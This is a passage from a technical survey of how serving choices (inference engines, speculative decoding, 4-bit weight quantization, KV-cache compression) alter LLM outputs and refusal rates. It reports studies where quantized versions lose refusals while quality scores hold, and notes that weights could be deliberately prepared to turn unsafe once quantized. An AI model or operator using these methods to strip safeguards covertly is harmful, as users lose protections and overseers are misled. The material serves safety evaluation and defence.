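The DeepSeek model's results span 8.9 points. The standard deviation between seeds was at most 1.3 points on any engine, so random variation within an engine is unlikely to explain the whole range. The difference between the models fits the idea that small disturbances change whether a model refuses only in borderline cases. Llama almost always refused, while the DeepSeek model complied about half the time and so probably had many more such cases.

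Ollama's low figure on the jailbreak test may reflect poor output rather than a safer model. A penalty that spoils worked solutions could also spoil harmful answers, causing attacks to fail. The team traced the causes of the score differences only on the mathematics and science tests, and did not repeat the jailbreak test with the defaults corrected. Without Ollama, the range shrinks to 4.7 points, which is a better guide to the effect of the engine's arithmetic, though LMDeploy's extra token may still contribute.

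### Switching one component inside an engine

Verma changed one component of vLLM at a time. FlashAttention and FlashInfer are two libraries of attention kernels that can divide the earlier tokens into blocks differently. On 256 GSM8K problems with greedy decoding, switching between them changed 55.1% of Qwen3-8B's replies. With a shorter limit on reply length, the figures were 52.0% for Qwen3-8B, 43.0% for Mistral-7B and 39.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. Repeat runs with the same library differed on only 0.86% of prompts, so ordinary variation between runs cannot explain the change. For Qwen3-8B, the two replies typically diverged after about 224 characters.

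Qwen3-8B got 90.2% of the problems right with FlashAttention and 92.6% with FlashInfer. The gap is six problems on a single set, too few to show that either library is better.

Prefix caching can also change the order of addition, because the engine processes only the new tokens instead of the whole prompt. A user who sends the same request twice can therefore get two different replies, because the second request uses the cache that the first one filled.

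In the prefix-caching test, 47% of Qwen3-8B's replies changed. The test also covered two other models. The table gives averages over five sets of 200 GSM8K problems, with the variation between sets after the ± sign.

| Model | Text divergence | Net change in accuracy, in points | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 46.9% | −0.10 ± 0.66 | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.3% | +0.90 ± 1.43 | 2.0% | 2.9% |
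| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.9% | 0.00 ± 0.55 | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Only about 3 to 5% of the replies whose text changed went from right to wrong. Most of the others reached the same result in different words. Neither experiment measured refusals, and Verma ran no repeated comparison of task results for the attention libraries, so this reassuring result applies only to caching on short mathematics problems.

Caching cut the average time per query by a factor of 5.4 to 8.3 when 40 queries shared an opening of about 3,000 tokens, so operators have a strong reason to leave it on.

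### Speculative decoding

A large model generates text slowly partly because it has to read nearly all its weights from memory for each token. Checking several drafted tokens together takes little longer than generating one, and speculative decoding exploits this. Chordiya (2026), in *Lossless but Not Free*, sets out the standard procedure. Let q be the small model's probability for a token and p the large model's:

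1. The small model drafts several tokens, drawing each one according to q.
2. The large model computes p for every drafted position in a single pass.
3. The engine goes through the draft in order and accepts each token with probability min(1, p/q).
4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p − q). If it accepts the whole draft, it draws one extra token from the large model's distribution.

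In exact arithmetic, this gives the same distribution of outputs as the large model alone, however poor the draft. A token reaches the output as an accepted draft with probability q · min(1, p/q), which equals min(p, q). It arrives as a replacement with probability max(0, p − q), because the total chance of a rejection is the sum of max(0, p − q) over all tokens, and that sum cancels when the engine normalizes the replacement probabilities. Adding the two gives

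min(p, q) + max(0, p − q) = p

Suppose the large model gives "yes" 60% and "no" 40%, while the small model gives them 80% and 20%. A drafted "yes" is accepted with probability 0.6/0.8, or 75%, so accepted drafts of "yes" make up 60% of outputs. A drafted "no" is always accepted, which adds another 20%. In the remaining 20% of cases, a drafted "yes" is rejected and replaced with "no", the only token to which the small model gave too little probability. The output is therefore "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%, which matches the large model. With greedy decoding, a drafted token is accepted if it is the large model's top choice.

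Chordiya checked this by comparing about 9,200 tokens from each method and detected no difference in how often each token appeared. Comparing pooled counts could miss errors that depend on context, but the methods also produced identical text for all five prompts tested with greedy decoding in FP32 on a CPU.

Practical systems depart from the theory in three ways. The first is rounding. The large model checks drafted tokens in groups but would otherwise generate them one at a time, and the two computations can round differently. Chordiya found that, on a laptop GPU running a quantized model, evaluating the last tokens in a group of five instead of singly changed the logits by up to about 0.1, even without drafting. vLLM's documentation page *Speculative Decoding* describes the method as lossless only up to the precision of the hardware.

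*Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference* (Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets, 2026) measured the effect with Orthrus, which adds a drafting component to an existing model. With greedy decoding and replies of up to 128 tokens, Orthrus's text matched the original model's exactly on 45% of 1,190 prompts in BF16, 87% in FP16 and 100% in FP32. Higher precision alone removed every mismatch, so the algorithm itself was sound. The BF16 match rate ranged from 88% for correcting English grammar to 11% for writing English poems, where many next words are plausible. One mismatch differed only in saying that fluoride may "cause" damage instead of "create" it. Koziev and colleagues found no consistent drop in scores on three benchmarks.

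To run faster, some systems also keep tokens that the strict acceptance rule would reject. This gives up the guarantee, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, but the loss of quality can be small. On 220 prompts to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, replies under one lenient rule were equivalent in quality to the original's, to within 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, as rated by another language model.

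The third departure is faulty code. When a server applies speculative decoding to a batch, each request may accept a different number of drafted tokens, and the software must realign the position numbers, attention masks and caches. *Batch Speculative Decoding Done Right* (Zhang, Dey and colleagues, 2025) tested two public research implementations that got this wrong. Their greedy output matched ordinary decoding on at most 3.5% of prompts, and one answered a prompt about the weather by repeating the word "not". The other also drew the extra token in step 4 from the small model instead of the large one. Versions that kept everything aligned matched on 91 to 97% of prompts, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining mismatches to rounding and tie-breaking.

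### Three faults at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, three infrastructure faults made some replies from Anthropic's Claude models worse. The company described them in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

The first fault began on August 5, when some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for a forthcoming context window of one million tokens. At first it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29 a routine change in load balancing sent more short requests to those servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users were affected much more than the average suggests. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on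 Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Anthropic corrected the routing logic on September 4. The postmortem does not explain why the long-context configuration gave worse replies to short requests.

On August 25 a misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips began occasionally giving a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. As a result, an English reply might contain a Thai or Chinese word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change.

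The compiler fault had a longer history:

1. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared at temperature zero, and they added a workaround.
2. They later traced this to mixed precision. The models computed probabilities in BF16, but the compiler ran some operations in FP32, so two steps could disagree about which token ranked first.
3. On August 26, 2025, they deployed new sampling code that fixed the mismatch, and removed the workaround.
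4. The workaround had also been hiding a separate bug. The servers used a fast approximate method to find the most probable tokens, which should have made mistakes only among unlikely ones. For certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results, and could drop the likeliest token.

Anthropic confirmed the effect on Haiku 3.5 and believes that some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 may also have been affected. It began reversing the change on September 4, one model at a time, then replaced the approximate method with an exact one and moved more operations to FP32. Anthropic does not say what share of traffic the corrupted probabilities or the compiler fault affected.

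Diagnosis took weeks. On September 9, Anthropic's public status log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed only two resolved faults and reported that complaints about Opus 4.1 were still under investigation.

Ordinary evaluations missed the faults for several reasons. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests can lower a benchmark score by at most 0.8 points, and Anthropic concedes that its evaluations were too noisy. Claude often recovered from an isolated wrong token, so the final answer could still be right. The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Users' reports conflicted because each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. Tests that reach only correctly configured servers also can't detect a routing error, which is one reason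 Anthropic decided to run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

### Telling a fault from a legitimate difference

Two correct engines can produce different text, so a mismatch does not prove a fault. *SpecPilot* (2026), a paper on automating the design of speculative decoding systems, gives a sharper test. If every token is the top choice in a pass over the exact weights, rounding can change the text only where two tokens are nearly tied. When an existing speculative system first diverged from ordinary decoding, the log-probabilities of the two competing tokens differed by at most 0.232, so one was at most 1.26 times as likely as the other. Faults are not limited to near ties, and Anthropic's compiler bug could remove the top token however far ahead it was.

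Common tests do not apply this criterion. A test that requires identical text would reject Orthrus in BF16, even though that system is correct. *SpecPilot* warns that measuring task accuracy misses faulty systems, so its test statistically compares every token with the existing system's output.

Kaplan checks for faults by including a condition in which quality should not change. Strict speculative decoding has to produce the large model's distribution, so if a judge consistently rates its replies better or worse than the large model's, something in the code must be wrong. This check exposed two defects during development. It also has to allow for rounding, because the strict rule rejected 0.7% of drafted tokens even when the large model was also the drafting model.

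Ollama's defaults fit neither category, because the software worked as its developers had configured it and the tokens it chose were often far from tied with the reference's. An operator who finds such differences can correct them completely, but comparing rounding errors would not reveal their cause. Comparing the token IDs that each engine feeds to the model would have exposed the extra beginning-of-sequence token before anyone ran a benchmark.

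## Weight quantization

Quantization rounds a model's weights to a format with fewer bits, so an engine that loads the quantized weights starts from different numbers than one that loads the originals. The rounding errors are far larger than those from adding numbers in a different order. In four bits, rounding can easily change a small weight by half its value.

Operators accept this because it saves memory and time. A model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 GB in BF16 and a little over 4 GB in a 4-bit format. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares speeds for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. When each user received 50 tokens per second, a 4-bit version on four GPUs produced at least 3.7 times as much text per GPU as the BF16 version on eight.

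### Rounding to four bits

The simplest method, symmetric quantization, maps each weight *w* in a block to a whole number *q* between two limits at equal distances from zero. With *b* bits per weight, the steps are:

s = max|w| / (2^(b−1) − 1)

q = round(w / s)

ŵ = s · q

The file stores *q* for each weight and one scale, *s*, for the whole block. The engine multiplies *q* by *s* to get ŵ, the restored weight. With four bits, *q* runs from −7 to 7. If a block holds the weights 0.12, −0.54, 0.31 and 1.40, the scale is 1.40 / 7 = 0.2.

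| Original weight | w / s | Stored q | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 |
| −0.54 | −2.7 | −3 | −0.6 |
| 0.31 | 1.55 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 1.40 | 7 | 7 | 1.4 |

Rounding leaves the largest weight unchanged but increases the smallest by two thirds. Without 1.40 in the block, the scale would be 0.54 / 7, or about 0.077, and the other three weights would become 0.154, −0.54 and 0.309. Their average error would fall from 0.077 to 0.012. A single large value therefore makes the rounding coarser for every other weight in its block.

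Smaller blocks reduce the rounding error, but each block needs its own scale. A 16-bit scale adds an eighth of a bit per weight in blocks of 128 and a whole bit in blocks of 16.

Floating-point formats also use scales. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes an FP8 version in which one scale per matrix maps the largest value into the FP8 range. The developers left the attention layers and the mixture-of-experts routers in BF16 as a precaution. The file still shrank from 63.5 GB to 32 GB, because they converted about 94% of the parameters.

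### What GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF preserve

Rounding every weight to the nearest available value minimizes the error in each weight, but the model's behavior depends on each layer's output, which sums many weights multiplied by their inputs. GPTQ and AWQ, two common 4-bit methods, therefore run sample text, called calibration data, through the model to measure each layer's inputs.

GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in sequence. After each step, it adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded so that the layer's output on the sample text changes as little as possible. Suppose weights are rounded to the nearest multiple of 0.2, and the weights 0.12 and 0.31 always receive equal inputs, so only their sum, 0.43, affects the output. Rounding them separately gives 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. GPTQ rounds 0.12 to 0.2, subtracts the excess 0.08 from 0.31, and rounds the resulting 0.23 to 0.2. The sum is then 0.4, much closer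 to 0.43, although the second weight ends up further from its original value than if it had been rounded separately.

AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) reduces the rounding error in weights whose inputs tend to be large, since errors there affect the output most. It multiplies these weights by a factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor. If 0.12 is such a weight and the factor is 2, AWQ rounds 0.24 to 0.2. Halving the input has the same effect as halving the weight, so the weight effectively becomes 0.1. The error is 0.02, compared with 0.08 from rounding 0.12 directly to 0.2.

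GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, supports a range of precisions. In the name Q4_K_M, the 4 is the nominal number of bits. The K stands for a scheme that groups small blocks into larger ones and also quantizes the scales. The M, for "medium", means some of the more sensitive matrices keep more bits than the rest. Basic GGUF quantization selects those matrices by their role in the model and needs no calibration data.

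None of these methods measures refusals. A quantized model can closely match the original on ordinary text and still respond differently to harmful requests, which are rare or absent in the calibration data.

### Good quality scores with fewer refusals

Kadadekar tested whether operators can rely on quality scores to judge if a quantized model is still safe. The study covers 51 combinations of model and format, consisting of one high-precision baseline for each of six models (Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, Phi-2 and Mistral 7B) and 45 lower-bit versions. Kadadekar ran every combination on the same quality prompts, for tasks such as summarizing and coding, and the same safety prompts, which covered harmful requests, jailbreaks, truthfulness and social bias.

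Quality and safety had no consistent relationship. Kadadekar compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures, and in every pair the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. For example, BERTScore, which rates how close a reply is in meaning to a reference answer, correlated positively with the refusal rate in three models and negatively in the other three.

In ten versions, refusals fell by 11 to 68 percentage points, while quality dropped by at most two points in nine of them and at most five in the tenth. The table shows the two largest drops in refusals among GPTQ versions and the smallest drop among the ten.

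| Version | Change in BERTScore, in points | Change in refusal rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Mistral 7B, Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |

An operator who checked safety only when quality looked suspicious could have approved all ten. A quality check would have caught both 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B, which lost quality as well as safety.

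Seven of the ten came from the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions. The other three were nominally two- or three-bit GGUF files.

| Format | Versions tested | Quality held, refusals fell | Rejected after safety tests | Largest change in refusals according to a judge model, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.73 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2.73 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 2 | 3 | 16.36 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 4 | 56.82 |
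| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 5 | 51.36 |

Kadadekar treats Q5_K_M as the lowest precision that looked acceptable across all six models, but still recommends testing it. The number of bits cannot fully explain the contrast with AWQ and GPTQ, because Q4_K_M has about as many bits as they do and changed refusals far less. The software may explain some of the contrast, since the GGUF files ran in Ollama and the AWQ and GPTQ versions ran in other programs, and differences between engines can change a model's scores considerably. One model's quality score also rose by eight points, which is an odd result of rounding and another reason to suspect that something besides the weights changed.

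Gemma 3 12B labeled the safety replies, and Claude Sonnet 4 relabeled 11,470 of them. The two models agreed on 89.9% of the relabeled replies, and using Claude's labels did not remove any of the ten cases.

Measurements inside the models, including the refusal direction, the uncertainty at the first token, and changes in confidence, could not identify the dangerous versions. Kadadekar also looked at the neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts. These had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, which might help explain why quantization affects refusals at all. But the ratio was about the same in versions that kept refusing, so it can't be used to identify the dangerous ones.

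### An index of refusal phrases

The loss of stock opening phrases was a better warning sign. Kadadekar combined four features into a Refusal Template Stability Index: the share of refusals that start with the most common opening, the proportion of distinct openings, how evenly the refusals spread across those openings, and the average length of a refusal. The index is a weighted sum:

index = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

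Each φ is the size of one feature's change from the baseline, rescaled so that the smallest change in the study is 0 and the largest is 1. Each weight *w* in this formula is proportional to how strongly that feature correlated with lost refusals. A score below 0.10 means low risk, and a score of 0.40 or more means high risk. In the GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, the share of the most common opening fell by 34 points and refusals became 68 tokens longer on average, giving a score of 0.43.

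With the cut-off at 0.10, the index flagged all ten dangerous versions for a full safety test and put 23 of the 45 quantized versions in the low-risk group. The best single feature, the proportion of distinct openings, flagged nine of the ten. Part of this success may be an artifact of how Kadadekar counted refusals, which was by matching stock phrases as well as with the judge. The phrase-matching count falls when a model declines in new words.

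The index needs recalibration for other models because its weights, ranges and cut-offs all come from these 45 versions. Adding one version with a much larger change in refusal length would lower every other version's score on that feature. Kadadekar refit the weights and ranges 45 times, leaving out one version each time, and got the same result, but still used the full set to choose the features and cut-offs. Kadadekar calls for recalibration when using a different type of judge, models of 13 billion parameters or more, or prompts that are not in English or span several turns.

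The index can fail badly outside its intended use. In an attempt to apply it to public data, Llama-2-7B-chat had refused 79 of 100 jailbreak prompts, always with the same opening, while a different model, Vicuna-13B, had refused none. The index came out at 0, or "low risk", because without refusals from Vicuna there were no openings to compare. Kadadekar treats this result as missing data. Even where the index works, an operator still has to generate replies to harmful prompts, but doesn't have to judge them.

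### Evidence that moderate quantization is harmless

Earlier work on larger models was much more reassuring. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) compressed three models with 13 billion parameters and scored them from 0 to 100 on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including toxicity, privacy, fairness and ethics. With eight bits, no score fell by three points or more. With four bits, Llama 2 13B Chat either improved or lost no more than five points on each aspect.

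The model's score on an ethics test, which asks it to recognize immoral actions, rose from 54.1 to 62.8 with AWQ and to 76.3 with GPTQ. The GPTQ version was harder to fool with sentences that made such actions look acceptable, and it also declined to answer far fewer questions. Declining less often can therefore improve a model's result on this test of trustworthiness but worsen it on a test of harmful requests. The gains mostly appeared where the original model had done badly, and the ethics gain disappeared at three bits.

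Quantizing to three bits also caused severe losses that ordinary benchmarks understated. With GPTQ, the score for avoiding toxicity fell by about 50 points, while the score on a general knowledge test fell by only about eight. The 3-bit version answered 80% of the prompts designed to elicit toxic text, compared with 10 to 60% for the more precise versions, even with a system prompt to avoid toxic content. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the model losing its ability to follow instructions. AWQ did better, losing at most about ten points, on the fairness score.

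Later studies often find small changes at four bits too. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025), five people with linguistics degrees rated replies to 1,067 difficult safety questions. They rated 90.6% of the replies from Llama 3.1 8B as safe, and 90.8% after 4-bit quantization with QUIK, a method that leaves some important weights unrounded. A 2-bit version made with another method scored 78.8%, partly because 6.3% of its replies were gibberish or repetition.

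*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) tested four ordinary chat models on 313 forbidden requests. The 4-bit versions refused slightly more often than the originals, and their replies were no more harmful.

| Model | Refusals, BF16 → 4-bit | Harmful replies, BF16 → 4-bit | Change in internal margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 38.3% → 40.3% | 20.4% → 18.8% | −0.088 |
| Qwen3 4B | 70.6% → 72.8% | 4.8% → 4.8% | −0.052 |
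| Qwen3 8B | 75.4% → 78.9% | 6.7% → 5.4% | −0.044 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 95.8% → 96.2% | 2.2% → 2.2% | −0.013 |

The last column shows a margin measured with a tool that reads which words a model is ready to use just before its reply begins. The margin is high if words about danger and refusal appear mainly on dangerous prompts and words of compliance do not. It shrank in all three Qwen3 models. Prosvirnin and colleagues interpret this as a weakness that other attacks might expose, but they did not test such attacks, and Kadadekar's experience with internal measurements is a reason for caution.

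Beam, the largest model with published figures, also changed little. Reflection AI measured how often it refused a harmful request or steered the conversation elsewhere. The rate was 88.9% in BF16, 89.7% in FP8 and 88.5% in NVFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format from NVIDIA. Individual responses could still have changed in opposite directions, leaving the average about the same.

### Why the studies disagree

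Model size probably accounts for some of the difference. In Kadadekar's GPTQ results, refusals fell by 68 points for a model with 1 billion parameters, 55 for Phi-2 with 2.7 billion, 21 for a 3-billion-parameter model and 12 for Mistral 7B. Accuracy shows a similar pattern. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, the Q4_K_M format lowered accuracy by 5.3 points at 0.9 billion parameters, 6.9 at 3.7 billion, 2.1 at 7 billion and not at all at 32 billion. But no one has measured refusals in a single family and format from 1 billion parameters to hundreds of billions, and Beam differs from the small models in much more than size.

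The best format also depends on the model, so a result for one pair of model and format is a poor guide to another. Kharinaev and colleagues, using a language model as judge, found that 4-bit QUIK left Llama 3.1 8B as safe as before, while AWQ lowered its safety score by 3.6 points. The order reversed for Mistral 7B, which lost 8.4 points with QUIK and 1.7 with AWQ.

Studies of the same model can also give conflicting results. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) tested Qwen3 4B, one of the models in the table above, on 300 unsafe requests. The original complied with 14.7%, an AWQ version with 11.0% and another 4-bit version with 19.0%. On requests for help with deception, which were often morally ambiguous, compliance rose from 42.7% to 45.3% with AWQ and to 53.7% with the other 4-bit format. Quantization may therefore affect ambiguous requests more than blatant ones, which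 would fit the idea that only evenly balanced refusals are at risk. However, the other 4-bit version complied with only 13 more unsafe requests than the original.

The effects of quantization can also depend on the random sample of text used for calibration. Hong and colleagues repeated their 4-bit GPTQ compression with three such samples, and the scores for fairness, ethics and resistance to misleading examples varied by more than five points. At 3 bits, the variation reached 15 points. A study that quantizes a model only once cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of the sample.

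Some methods also fine-tune the model on examples while compressing it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, found that this can make a model much less safe. Before quantization, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful reply to 0.3% of harmful requests. Quantizing it to four bits with AQLM, a method that includes fine-tuning, raised this to 18.5% when the fine-tuning used ten harmless examples and to 77.4% when it used ten harmful ones. At eight bits the figures were almost as high, 17.1% and 75.3%. Rounding is much finer at eight bits, so most of the increase probably came from the fine-tuning.

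The method a study uses to identify refusals can affect the measured refusal rate as much as quantization does. For one version of Mistral 7B in Kadadekar's study, phrase matching and the judge model gave refusal rates 65 percentage points apart. Prosvirnin and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3 4B with extra safety training. It usually began by telling the user the request was illegal and then offered an alternative, but phrase matching counted no refusals.

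Judges can also mistake nonsense for compliance. In Agnihotri and colleagues' tests, a 4-bit version of Qwen3 1.7B seemed to comply with 77.6% of unsafe requests, up from 56.7%. But 42% of its replies were highly repetitive, compared with 3% of the original's. When asked for an insult, it kept repeating sentences about "insinuating". Its coding score also fell from 41% to 9%, so some of the apparent loss of safety was a general breakdown. Kharinaev and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their human raters a separate category for errors.

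### Keeping refusals intact

Ordinary quantization methods try to reproduce each layer's output on typical text. Safety-aware methods add a second goal. Chen and colleagues repair a model after quantization:

1. The original and the quantized model answer the same prompts.
2. Each pair of replies becomes a training example, with the original's reply marked as the better one.
3. An importance score, the size of each weight multiplied by how sensitive the model's predictions are to it, identifies the weights that matter most for safety.
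4. Training changes only those weights to make the better replies more likely, and the method rounds the changes to the low-bit format.

For a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat, the method cut harmful replies from 42.2% to 1.8% when it updated 60% of the weights, and to 13.9% when it updated 20%. Updating every weight gave 1.6% but took 2.1 GPU-hours instead of 1.2. The main benefit of selecting weights was therefore shorter computing time. The method also relies on the original model's reply being safer, which is not true for every prompt.

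A variant that needs no training keeps the safety-critical weights at 16 bits and rounds the others to 4. At a sampling temperature of 0.95, the original Llama model gave harmful replies to 29.8% of harmful requests, an ordinary AWQ version to 37.1%, and the protected version to 30.6%. If the paper's default of treating 60% of the weights as critical applied here, the weights would average 11.2 bits each, which would eliminate most of the memory saving. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) also protects selected weights, but chooses those that matter for fairness as well as safety.

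Other methods change the quantization itself. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) argues that matching the original model's outputs is not enough, and adds a safety term to the loss that the method minimizes. *Q-realign* (2026) keeps each layer's activations close to the original's for harmless inputs, but pushes them away from the harmless region for malicious ones, so that the model can tell the two apart more easily. This could make a poorly aligned model safer than it was before quantization, but the quantized model is then no longer just an approximation of the original.

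A developer can also include the rounding in training, so that the model learns to work with low-precision weights. This alone does not ensure that the model keeps refusing harmful requests. When Chen and colleagues tested one such method, LLM-QAT, the 4-bit Llama model still gave harmful replies to 16.9% of requests after training on harmless examples. The training rewarded useful answers but did not specifically reward refusals.

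With any quantization method, the most direct safeguard is to run the safety tests on the version people will use. This also guards against deliberate tampering, because a publisher can prepare a model's weights to behave well at full precision and badly once quantized. Reflection AI serves Beam in NVFP4 and reports refusal rates for both that format and BF16. Those rates don't cover versions that users make by converting the BF16 weights to another format, such as a 4-bit GGUF file.

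## Compressing the key-value cache

A model's weights take up the same memory however many people use it, but the key-value cache grows with every token of every open conversation. In the earlier 32-layer example model, one conversation of 128,000 tokens fills almost 17 GB, more than the BF16 weights of an 8-billion-parameter model. An operator can shrink the cache by storing each number in fewer bits, or by discarding the keys and values of tokens that seem unimportant. Both methods leave the weights at full precision, so a provider can change what the model refuses while truthfully saying that it serves the original model.

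### Refusals lost at low precision

Cache quantization uses the same scale-and-round arithmetic as weight quantization, but the engine has to do it during the conversation, as the model computes each token's key and value. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) measured the effect on refusals. They tested eleven chat models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on 1,894 prompts from five test sets, with greedy decoding and no system prompt. A classifier labeled each reply as refusal or compliance and agreed with human raters on 94% of a sample of 200.

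Their main measure is the share of a model's original refusals that turn into compliance. The table gives this share for six of the models on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests.

| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | Perplexity, 16 → 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.7% | 15.2% | 17.1% | 80.2% | 5.22 → 5.37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.2% | 90.3% | 80.6% | 80.2% | 6.52 → 44,985 |
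| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 3.7% | 51.6% | 85.5% | 6.86 → 7.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% | 6.43 → 7.18 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% | 7.73 → 7.85 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.4% | 3.71 → 4.09 |

With a 4-bit cache, Mistral 7B complied with 50 of the 328 requests it had originally refused. Its refusal rate fell only from 63.1% to 61.9%, because it also refused about 44 requests that it had answered before. The similar counts suggest that rounding mainly affected requests that were already borderline for the model. Most other results are consistent with this explanation. Apart from Qwen2.5 7B, every model that originally refused more than 90% of the requests lost at most 5.4% of its refusals at four bits. On HarmBench, a test set on which the models originally refused less often, the losses at four bits rose to 5.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and 13.3% for DeepSeek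 7B.

Qwen2.5 7B already failed at six bits. On a small set written by the team, it complied with 5 of the 18 direct harmful requests it had originally refused. Its pass rate on a test of following formatting instructions fell from 69.5% to 16.8%. At four bits, it also refused 97% of harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, up from 5%. Because the model was failing in general, its figure of 90.3% reflects more than a loss of safety. Gemma 2 9B kept its refusals down to three bits and lost nearly all of them at two, so the precision at which refusals fail differs between models.

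### Why perplexity misses the loss

Developers usually check a compressed cache by measuring perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a reference text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5.

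Mistral's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by a factor of only 1.03 with the cache at four bits, which means the typical probability of the correct token fell from 19.2% to 18.6%. That average covers thousands of ordinary tokens and no harmful requests. The test also supplies the correct preceding text at every step, so one bad token choice cannot lead to a different reply, as it can in a conversation. In the 50 replies that changed from refusal to compliance, Mistral's text typically departed from the original at the sixth token, and never later than the 31st.

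Perplexity does reveal a general breakdown. For Qwen2.5 7B, it rose from 6.5 to 1,803 at six bits. It can also give a false alarm. Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity rose almost fivefold at three bits, but the model lost only 1.7% of its AdvBench refusals.

Statistics from speculative decoding also don't reliably show when cache compression has weakened a model's refusals. Xu and colleagues had Qwen2.5 7B check drafts from a smaller model and quantized only the larger model's cache. At three bits, the system refused none of the harmful requests, but it accepted 43.4% of drafted tokens, up from 38.8% at full precision.

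### Wide channels and narrow ones

Each key or value is a vector whose positions are called channels. A few channels, the outliers, have much wider ranges than the rest. If a whole layer shares one scale, the outliers make the rounding coarser for every other channel, as a single large weight does in its block. Suppose the widest channel has a range of 10 and the engine uses three bits, which gives seven steps of 1.43. A channel with a range of 2 then spans fewer than two steps and loses most of its information. If that channel had its own scale, its steps would be 0.29.

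Xu and colleagues argue that a model's refusals depend on a small number of channels, and that the remedy depends on whether these are narrow or wide. The average squared rounding error is the square of the step divided by 12, and the step is proportional to the range. Giving every channel its own scale therefore removes this share of the squared error in the channels that matter for safety:

1 − mean(R_S²) / R²

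R is the range of the layer's widest channel, and R_S is the range of each safety-critical channel.

- **R = 10, R_S = 2:** the result is 1 − 4/100 = 0.96. Separate scales remove 96% of the error, so an operator can keep the low precision and use finer scales.
- **R = 10, R_S = 9.5:** the result is 1 − 90.25/100, or about 0.10. The safety-critical channels are almost as wide as the widest one, so separate scales barely help. The operator has to store the affected layers in more bits.

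The formula assumes that rounding errors are spread evenly within each step, which is a rough approximation when a channel spans only one or two steps. It also predicts only the rounding error and can't be used on its own to predict refusals.

Experiments on Qwen2.5 7B support the claim that particular channels matter. Quantizing the 5% of first-layer channels with the largest values to three bits changed 16.1% of the model's AdvBench refusals, while quantizing a random 5% changed none. Most of the damage came from the keys, which determine how much attention each earlier token receives. Quantizing only the keys to four bits turned 92.2% of refusals into compliance, while quantizing only the values to four bits turned 0.6%.

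The study has less evidence for its boldest figure, that the directions controlling refusal are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to rounding noise than the model's activations as a whole. That range follows from an assumption about how weak the signal in those directions is. The team did not measure the signal's strength and chose the assumption because it would explain the results.

### A diagnostic for choosing the remedy

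Per-Channel Reduction (PCR) applies the same comparison to refusals instead of rounding error:

PCR = 1 − (flip rate with one scale per channel) / (flip rate with one scale per layer)

In Mistral 7B's most sensitive layer, the flip rates were 7.9% and 34.2%, which gives a PCR of 77%. The full procedure takes about 35 minutes on one GPU:

1. Quantize one layer at a time, leaving the others at 16 bits, and find the layer where the most refusals flip.
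2. Count how many layers flip more than 10% or 20% of refusals on their own.
3. Compute PCR at the most sensitive layer, using at least 20 prompts.
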